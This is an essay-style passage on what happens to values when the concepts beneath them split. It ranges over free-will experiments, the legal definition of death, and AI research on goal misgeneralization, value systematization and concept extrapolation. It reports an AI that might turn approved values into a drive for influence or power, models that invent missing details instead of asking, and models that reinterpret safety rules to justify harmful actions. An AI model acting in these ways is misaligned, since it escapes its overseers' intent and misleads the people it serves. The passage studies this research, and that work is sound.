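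Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler was one of the authors. The arguments did reduce belief in free will, by 0.29 of a standard deviation, but the effect was weaker by the end of the session. The results for behaviour and judgement were as follows:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
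|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 more | 0.12 less to 0.91 more |
| Punishment | 9 | 0.15 less | 0.36 less to 0.07 more |

Neither effect is statistically significant. The small experiments tended to find effects and the large ones tended not to, which usually means that small studies with null results went unpublished. Correcting for this brought both estimates to zero, though the correction is unreliable with so few experiments. Genschow and colleagues also mention a study of professional judges in which reading such a text shifted their belief in free will but not their judgements.

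This doesn't prove that values survive the loss of a belief beneath them, because most of these readers presumably still believed in free will when they set the sentence, even after a few pages of Crick. Most people start out believing in it, and a shift of 0.29 of a standard deviation leaves the average reader's belief below that of only about 61% of the people who didn't read the argument. The change may not last, either. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) no longer found an effect over time in its third experiment.

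Monroe and colleagues' work suggests another reason why moral judgements don't change when people give up a belief in free will. In their third study, changing people's general belief in free will had no effect on moral judgement, but what they thought about a particular person's ability to choose strongly affected it. If blame depends on things like whether someone was forced or too ill to choose, it never depended on the general belief. Accepting determinism would then not remove the difference between a thief, who chose to act, and a hostage, who was forced.

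Outside the laboratory, people who believe more strongly in free will do tend to judge wrongdoing more harshly. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people how much punishment was deserved for small wrongs, such as keeping the extra change a car-park attendant had handed over by mistake. Within a country, people whose belief was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings that were on average 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and its cause is uncertain. People may believe that wrongdoers chose freely because they want to punish them.

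People who leave a religion may change their beliefs greatly, but they are a self-selected group. The free-will experiments avoid that problem by assigning participants at random, but the participants' beliefs hardly changed. Nobody has combined a large change of belief with random assignment, and for deeply held beliefs it would probably be unethical to try.

### When death came apart

Sometimes a technology splits a concept for everyone at once, whether or not they want to change it. Before the 1950s, doctors seldom had to decide whether death meant the end of heartbeat, breathing or brain function, because the loss of one soon brought the loss of the others. Then mechanical ventilators began to keep some patients' blood circulating after their brains had stopped working. In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 such patients, in a state they called "beyond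 coma". Many rules depended on whether a person was dead, and it was no longer clear how those rules applied to these patients.

In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors declare a patient dead if the patient did not respond, move, breathe unaided or show reflexes, and if nothing had changed 24 hours later. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help to confirm the result. The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new criterion. Patients with no hope of recovery were a burden on their families, on hospitals and on others who needed the beds, and the old criterion caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. The committee chose a successor concept partly by asking what people needed the concept of death for, since neither reason is a discovery about what death is.

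The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law that most American states have since adopted in some form, followed at the start of the 1980s. It didn't choose between the candidates. A person is dead under the Act if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if there is "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The law thus kept one word and let either condition satisfy it. The rules that had depended on the word did not stay together so neatly:

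| Old rule | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Doctors treat a patient until death | Separated from death. In 1976 New Jersey's highest court cleared the way for Karen Ann Quinlan's father to have her ventilator withdrawn, although she was alive by either criterion. |
| Surgeons take vital organs only from the dead | Kept, with either criterion sufficient. Some ethicists want to abandon the rule. |
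| Causing a death can be murder | Kept. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts accepted brain death in upholding a murder conviction. |
| A declaration of death holds whatever the family believes | Divided by state. New Jersey does not allow doctors to use the brain criterion if it would violate the patient's religious beliefs. |
| The dead may be buried | Still follows the heartbeat in practice. Nobody buries a body while its heart beats. |

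These differences can have concrete effects. In December 2013, doctors in California declared a thirteen-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, dead by the brain criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive, and she remained on a ventilator until 2018, so she has two death certificates dated more than four years apart.

The Act's wording also doesn't clearly fit some cases that doctors treat as death. Some patients who pass every standard test for brain death still have a working hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control the body's salt and water, so not "all functions" have ceased. The other criterion has a similar problem, because surgeons may take organs a few minutes after a heart stops, when doctors might still be able to restart it. The heart has stopped permanently, since nobody will try to restart it, but perhaps not irreversibly.

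The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, began revising its legal definition of death in 2021. One proposal was to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" and "all functions" with a list of the brain functions that matter. Others wanted to keep the existing text, require full testing of the functions it names, or let people refuse the brain criterion. The commission paused the project in 2023 because it could not find enough agreement. Much of the dispute was over which losses should allow doctors to stop treatment or remove a heart, and there was little disagreement about what a hypothalamus does.

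The concerns behind the old rules, such as not killing patients for their organs, survived the split, but people had to decide rule by rule which successor concept each concern should follow, and after half a century they haven't finished. Neither of the quick answers fits this history. The record comes from courts and committees, so it shows what institutions decided but not what families came to feel. The case is also famous because it was hard. Concepts that split without dispute left no legislation, so a study of disputed cases will make the process look more difficult than it usually is.

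### Which part was the value?

Another selection effect is harder to remove, because it concerns what people count as a value. One participant in the online debate argues that humans seem good at preserving their true values partly because they decide afterwards which ones were true, and gives the example of contraception. Before it was effective, wanting sex and wanting children more or less came as a bundle. Afterwards people could have one without the other, and many did. Someone today may say that nothing important changed, because enjoying sex was the real value all along. But people surveyed beforehand would probably have given mixed answers, and some still reject that description today.

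The legal definition of death shows the same temptation. The presidential commission that recommended the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1981 presented the brain criterion as a new way to recognise what people had always meant by death. Critics thought it replaced that meaning with a different one. Both descriptions fit earlier practice, because cases that would have distinguished them almost never arose.

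The surveys of religion are less prone to hindsight bias where researchers questioned people before they left their religion, as in the youth study. But someone can score the same on "benevolence" at sixteen and twenty-six despite having changed their mind about whom to help and why. In a better study, researchers would ask believers what they would do in particular cases and which of their commitments they thought depended on God. They would later put the same questions to those who had lost the belief and to similar people who had kept it. If the commitments people had tied to God changed more than the rest, that would be good evidence that values follow the reasons people give for them. If not, the values may have depended little on the stated reasons.

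## When an old goal has several possible successors, should the learner choose, hedge or ask?

A learner can know what its goal was for and still find several successor concepts that fit. Suppose a collector tells a buyer to get as much jade as the budget allows. Mineralogists then discover that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in chemistry and structure but can look alike when polished. Theories of reference differ on what such words refer to, and the collector never said which mineral mattered because there seemed to be only one. The buyer can choose one successor, hedge by buying some of each, or ask the collector.

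### What a question is worth

Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 60% chance that both minerals count, a 30% chance that only jadeite does and a 10% chance that only nephrite does. The buyer can afford ten pieces of jadeite, ten of nephrite, or a mixed box with six of each. Each piece that counts is worth 1.

| Purchase | Both count (0.6) | Only jadeite (0.3) | Only nephrite (0.1) | Expected value | Worst case |
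|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten jadeite | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten nephrite | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Six of each | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9.6 | 6 |

The mixed box has the highest expected value. But a buyer who asks first can get the mixed box if both minerals count and ten pieces of the right mineral if only one does:

0.6 × 12 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11.2

Asking therefore adds 1.6, and is worth doing if it costs less than that in time and trouble.

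A buyer who distrusts the probabilities can compare the worst cases instead. Ten pieces of one mineral may be worth nothing, while the mixed box is worth at least 6. The mixed box also has the smallest maximum *regret*, the gap between what a purchase is worth and what the best purchase would have been worth. Its regret is at most 4, compared with 10 for either mineral alone.

Hedging can have a lower expected value than choosing. If the box held only five pieces of each mineral, it would be worth 8 on average, which is less than the average value of ten pieces of jadeite, though its worst outcome would still be better than that of the other options. And if the collector needed ten pieces for a necklace, six of the right mineral would be useless.

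### Comparing value across readings

These calculations assume that a piece of jadeite is worth the same to someone who wants only jadeite as to someone who wants both minerals, which mineralogy doesn't support. If each piece of jadeite were worth 2 to a collector who wanted only jadeite, ten pieces of jadeite would have an expected value of 12 and the mixed box only 11.4, so the buyer should no longer hedge.

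The worst-case comparison assumes less, only that a purchase with nothing the collector wants is worth zero on every reading. Whatever the scale, ten pieces of one mineral could then be worth zero, which is impossible for the mixed box.

The buyer's probabilities are guesses about what the collector would say, so an answer can replace them with certainty. In de Blanc's corridor, the value of the middle cell measured a resemblance, which no answer would have changed. Similarly, when a learner's goal is its own, its 0.6 may describe a decision it has not yet made, in which case it has nothing to find out.

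### Choosing a simpler value

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way a learner might choose. An agent that systematizes its values comes to treat its old values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The agent balances simplicity against *conservatism*, which means preserving the values and goals it already has, whereas a scientist balances simplicity against fit with the data.

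Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. It gives answers where those intuitions conflict or offer none, but its followers have to accept conclusions that most people reject, so it appeals mainly to those who value simplicity far more than preserving their existing values. Other examples stay closer to the original values. Someone who cares about the people nearby may come to care about a much wider circle, and someone with many separate worries about harm to nature may become an environmentalist.

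With jade, simplicity and conservatism favour different successors. "Jadeite or nephrite" is an awkward concept to a mineralogist, because they belong to different mineral groups. "Jadeite" is simpler, and so perhaps is "beautiful stone". But the collector's reasons for every earlier purchase are preserved only if both minerals count. Ngo adds that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. A new world model can therefore make a different value look simple, even without new experience of what the agent cares about. Ngo doesn't think anyone yet has the theory needed to determine how much systematizing is right.

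The result may also be dangerous, because an AI might start with a mixture of values that people mostly approve of and systematize them into values that people don't. For example, it might turn a concern for emotional connection with people, or for appearing trustworthy, into a desire for influence over them. Curiosity and a liking for new tools might become a desire for power over the world. Ngo allows that some systematizing would be harmless or helpful, such as turning obedience and human morality into "doing what the human would have wanted" in idealized conditions. But the change would be hard to predict or detect, and a new situation might trigger it after training. Ngo calls all this speculative.

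### Is this just an ontological crisis?

One commenter on Ngo's post objects that an agent has no reason to make such a change. If the agent values several things for their own sake, a simpler value that covers them all is useful as a shortcut, but the agent should keep checking the shortcut against the originals. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy and still care about it only for Alice and Bob's sake. The commenter says people drift towards the broader value because they forget which was the means and which the end.

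The commenter thinks Ngo has confused this drift with an ontological crisis. Suppose you want a particular gear to turn once a minute, and then learn what the whole machine does. The commenter sees no reason for you to want anything different if you were right about the gear. Ngo replies that you may have to decide whether it is still the same gear as it wears down, you may learn from relativity that a minute depends on the observer, or you may realize that you cared about whichever gear drives the piston. The commenter answers that the first two cases are ontological crises, and that in the third you have learned what your value was without changing it.

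The commenter seems right that an error or gap in the old concept forces a change, while a preference for simplicity does not. But Ngo can reply that every real agent has an incomplete ontology, so gaps are common. It is still disputed how strongly agents prefer simple values. Something has to limit that preference because, as the commenter points out, the simplest values are no values at all. The jade buyer has to do something, since the old instruction no longer settles what to buy, but does not have to adopt the simplest replacement.

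Thane Ruthenis goes further in the comments on an earlier post, *Which values are stable under ontology*, suggesting that real values always survive a change of ontology, perhaps by definition. A child who comes home to find that nobody baked the promised cake still values cake. Another commenter replies that cake is good whether or not this one exists, whereas many believers think other things are good only because God exists. The definition would not help the buyer either, because people could decide only afterwards which value was the real one, as with contraception.

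### Keeping several candidates

Stuart Armstrong's approach postpones the choice. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, starts from the idea that most human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. The primer calls it *model splintering* when those features stop occurring together. For example, a police AI that had learned to define death as the heart stopping would arrest heart transplant surgeons. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. Like minimal change, this leaves open which part of the meaning matters most.

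In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a test with pictures of faces. In the training pictures, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". The AI then sees pictures where the word and the expression don't match. It should detect the mismatch and produce several possible interpretations of its reward, including one based on the expression and one based on the word.

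The new data help show which candidates are worth considering. Armstrong describes a program that learns to tell a picture of two zeros, one above the other, from a picture of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either zero would also be enough to tell the pictures apart. If the program then sees many pictures with a zero above a one, it has a reason to separate top from bottom. If it sees pictures that mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it has a reason to divide them differently. Similarly, mineralogy provides "jadeite" and "nephrite" as candidates for the buyer, but it doesn't determine which to choose.

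One cautious approach Armstrong suggests for an AI with several candidates is to add the logarithms of their values, so that doing fairly well on all of them beats doing very well on one. Suppose the buyer's two candidates are the number of pieces of jadeite and the number of pieces of nephrite, with 1 added to each so that zero has a logarithm. Ten pieces of one mineral score ln 11 + ln 1 ≈ 2.4, and six of each score 2 × ln 7 ≈ 3.9. Even five of each would score about 3.6, so with this rule the buyer would choose the smaller box, which they would reject using the expected-value sum.

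Armstrong calls such combinations a placeholder rather than a full method. They work badly when two candidate goals are directly opposed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, gives an artificial example in which someone wants a high bank balance. One possible successor to this goal is a high balance for ever. Another is a low balance as soon as the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a certain length. Once it does, the two goals cancel out and the AI has nothing to aim for. Armstrong replies that nothing in the person's behaviour or stated wishes supports the reversal, so the AI should give it little weight. This is sensible, but it means hedging depends on first judging which candidates to take seriously.

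### Asking people

Armstrong describes asking humans to resolve the remaining ambiguity as a "practical stopgap" that works while AI systems are much less capable than people, but does not expect it to work in the end.

Asking may not settle the matter, because people may have no settled answer. Armstrong's example is how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, which for most people is undefined until they work it out. If the collector has an even chance of not knowing which mineral matters, whichever reading is right, asking adds 0.8 instead of 1.6. A collector who makes up an answer to be polite could do more harm, because the buyer might then give up the mixed box for ten pieces of a mineral the collector does not want.

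Armstrong thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is a bigger difficulty. In his view, most of the problem is solved once an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making people happy. Suppose the collector loved old carvings and cared about jade only because the carvers had used it. Asked to choose between jadeite, nephrite and both, the collector says "both", and the buyer spends the whole budget on twelve uncarved stones. The collector has no use for them, although the calculation gives that purchase a value of 12.

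The buyer could set aside some probability for readings nobody has thought of, but, as with awareness growth, no rule determines what probability or value to give them. Asking the collector what the jade was for would help more, since an open question can reveal a reading that isn't on the list.

Current AI systems often fail to ask even when they could. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification, and that giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar findings that ten language models asked too few questions, with the problem growing worse as conversations went on, and that models with software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

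*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes valuing a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. By that measure, the collector's answer is worth about 1.3 bits. It would be worth the same if the dealer had only the mixed box left, even though it would then make no difference to the purchase. To decide whether to interrupt someone, a learner needs to know how much the answer would improve its action.

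### The coin and the end of the level

The best-known experiments on ambiguous goals use CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, but in training they always put it at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal.

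*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) shows how weakly such an agent pursues the coin. An agent trained in the usual way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

A little variety in training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and their agent learned to find it anywhere.

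Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is closer to the jade case. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the trainers wanted it to seek yellow things or lines, and the training reward fitted both goals.

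More recent work explains why ordinary training can fail to separate the true goal from a substitute. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers agents that are trained on levels of which very few distinguish the two goals, then used on levels of which most do. If only one training level in a hundred distinguishes them, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most about 1% of its average reward. But its regret on that level is large, which is a reason to train agents to minimize their greatest regret, the criterion that favoured the mixed box. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

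None of these studies directly changes a system's ontology. The coin and the end of the level were both visible throughout, and the researchers changed the levels rather than the agent's concepts. The experiments show which of two goals an agent pursues when both earned the same reward in training. An agent whose concepts had changed might behave differently.

### Language models and unfamiliar categories

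Language models also have to guess which goal lies behind a set of examples. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 5, 20 or 40 examples of an imaginary user's choices, in which a value always went with a surface feature. For example, the user might always choose a formally worded option that avoided harm over an informally worded one that was fair. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informally worded option that avoided harm or a formally worded one that was fair.

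The models followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, compared with 50% for guessing. More examples made no difference. Explicitly telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The examples fitted both readings, so these results do not prove that the models were wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a prediction based on the value is not always the reasonable one. In a separate check, people predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The models also did well when told which values the options expressed, so their main difficulty seems to be working out the value from the choices. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's models may do better.

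Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that an explanation can determine which successor a model adopts. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents explaining the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical training on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

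This is the closest of these experiments to the buyer's problem. The examples stayed the same, and the reasons behind them determined how the model behaved in categories the examples did not cover. But both copies already had the concepts of affordability and America, so neither had to revise its world model.

Explanations also affect how models apply rules. In a further test, Li and colleagues found that models trained on a short list of rules sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful actions. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced how often one model did this from 20% to 2%, while instead adding the same length of more detailed rules reduced it to 12%. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up on a larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, reports that training instilled the intended traits robustly, including in situations unlike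 those used in training.

A written statement of values can still leave several readings open. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one stated principle against another. Models from four companies ranked the principles differently, and the researchers found thousands of cases in which the developers' guidelines contradicted themselves or allowed more than one interpretation. If a model asked the people who wrote those guidelines what they had meant, they might, like the collector, have to decide for the first time.
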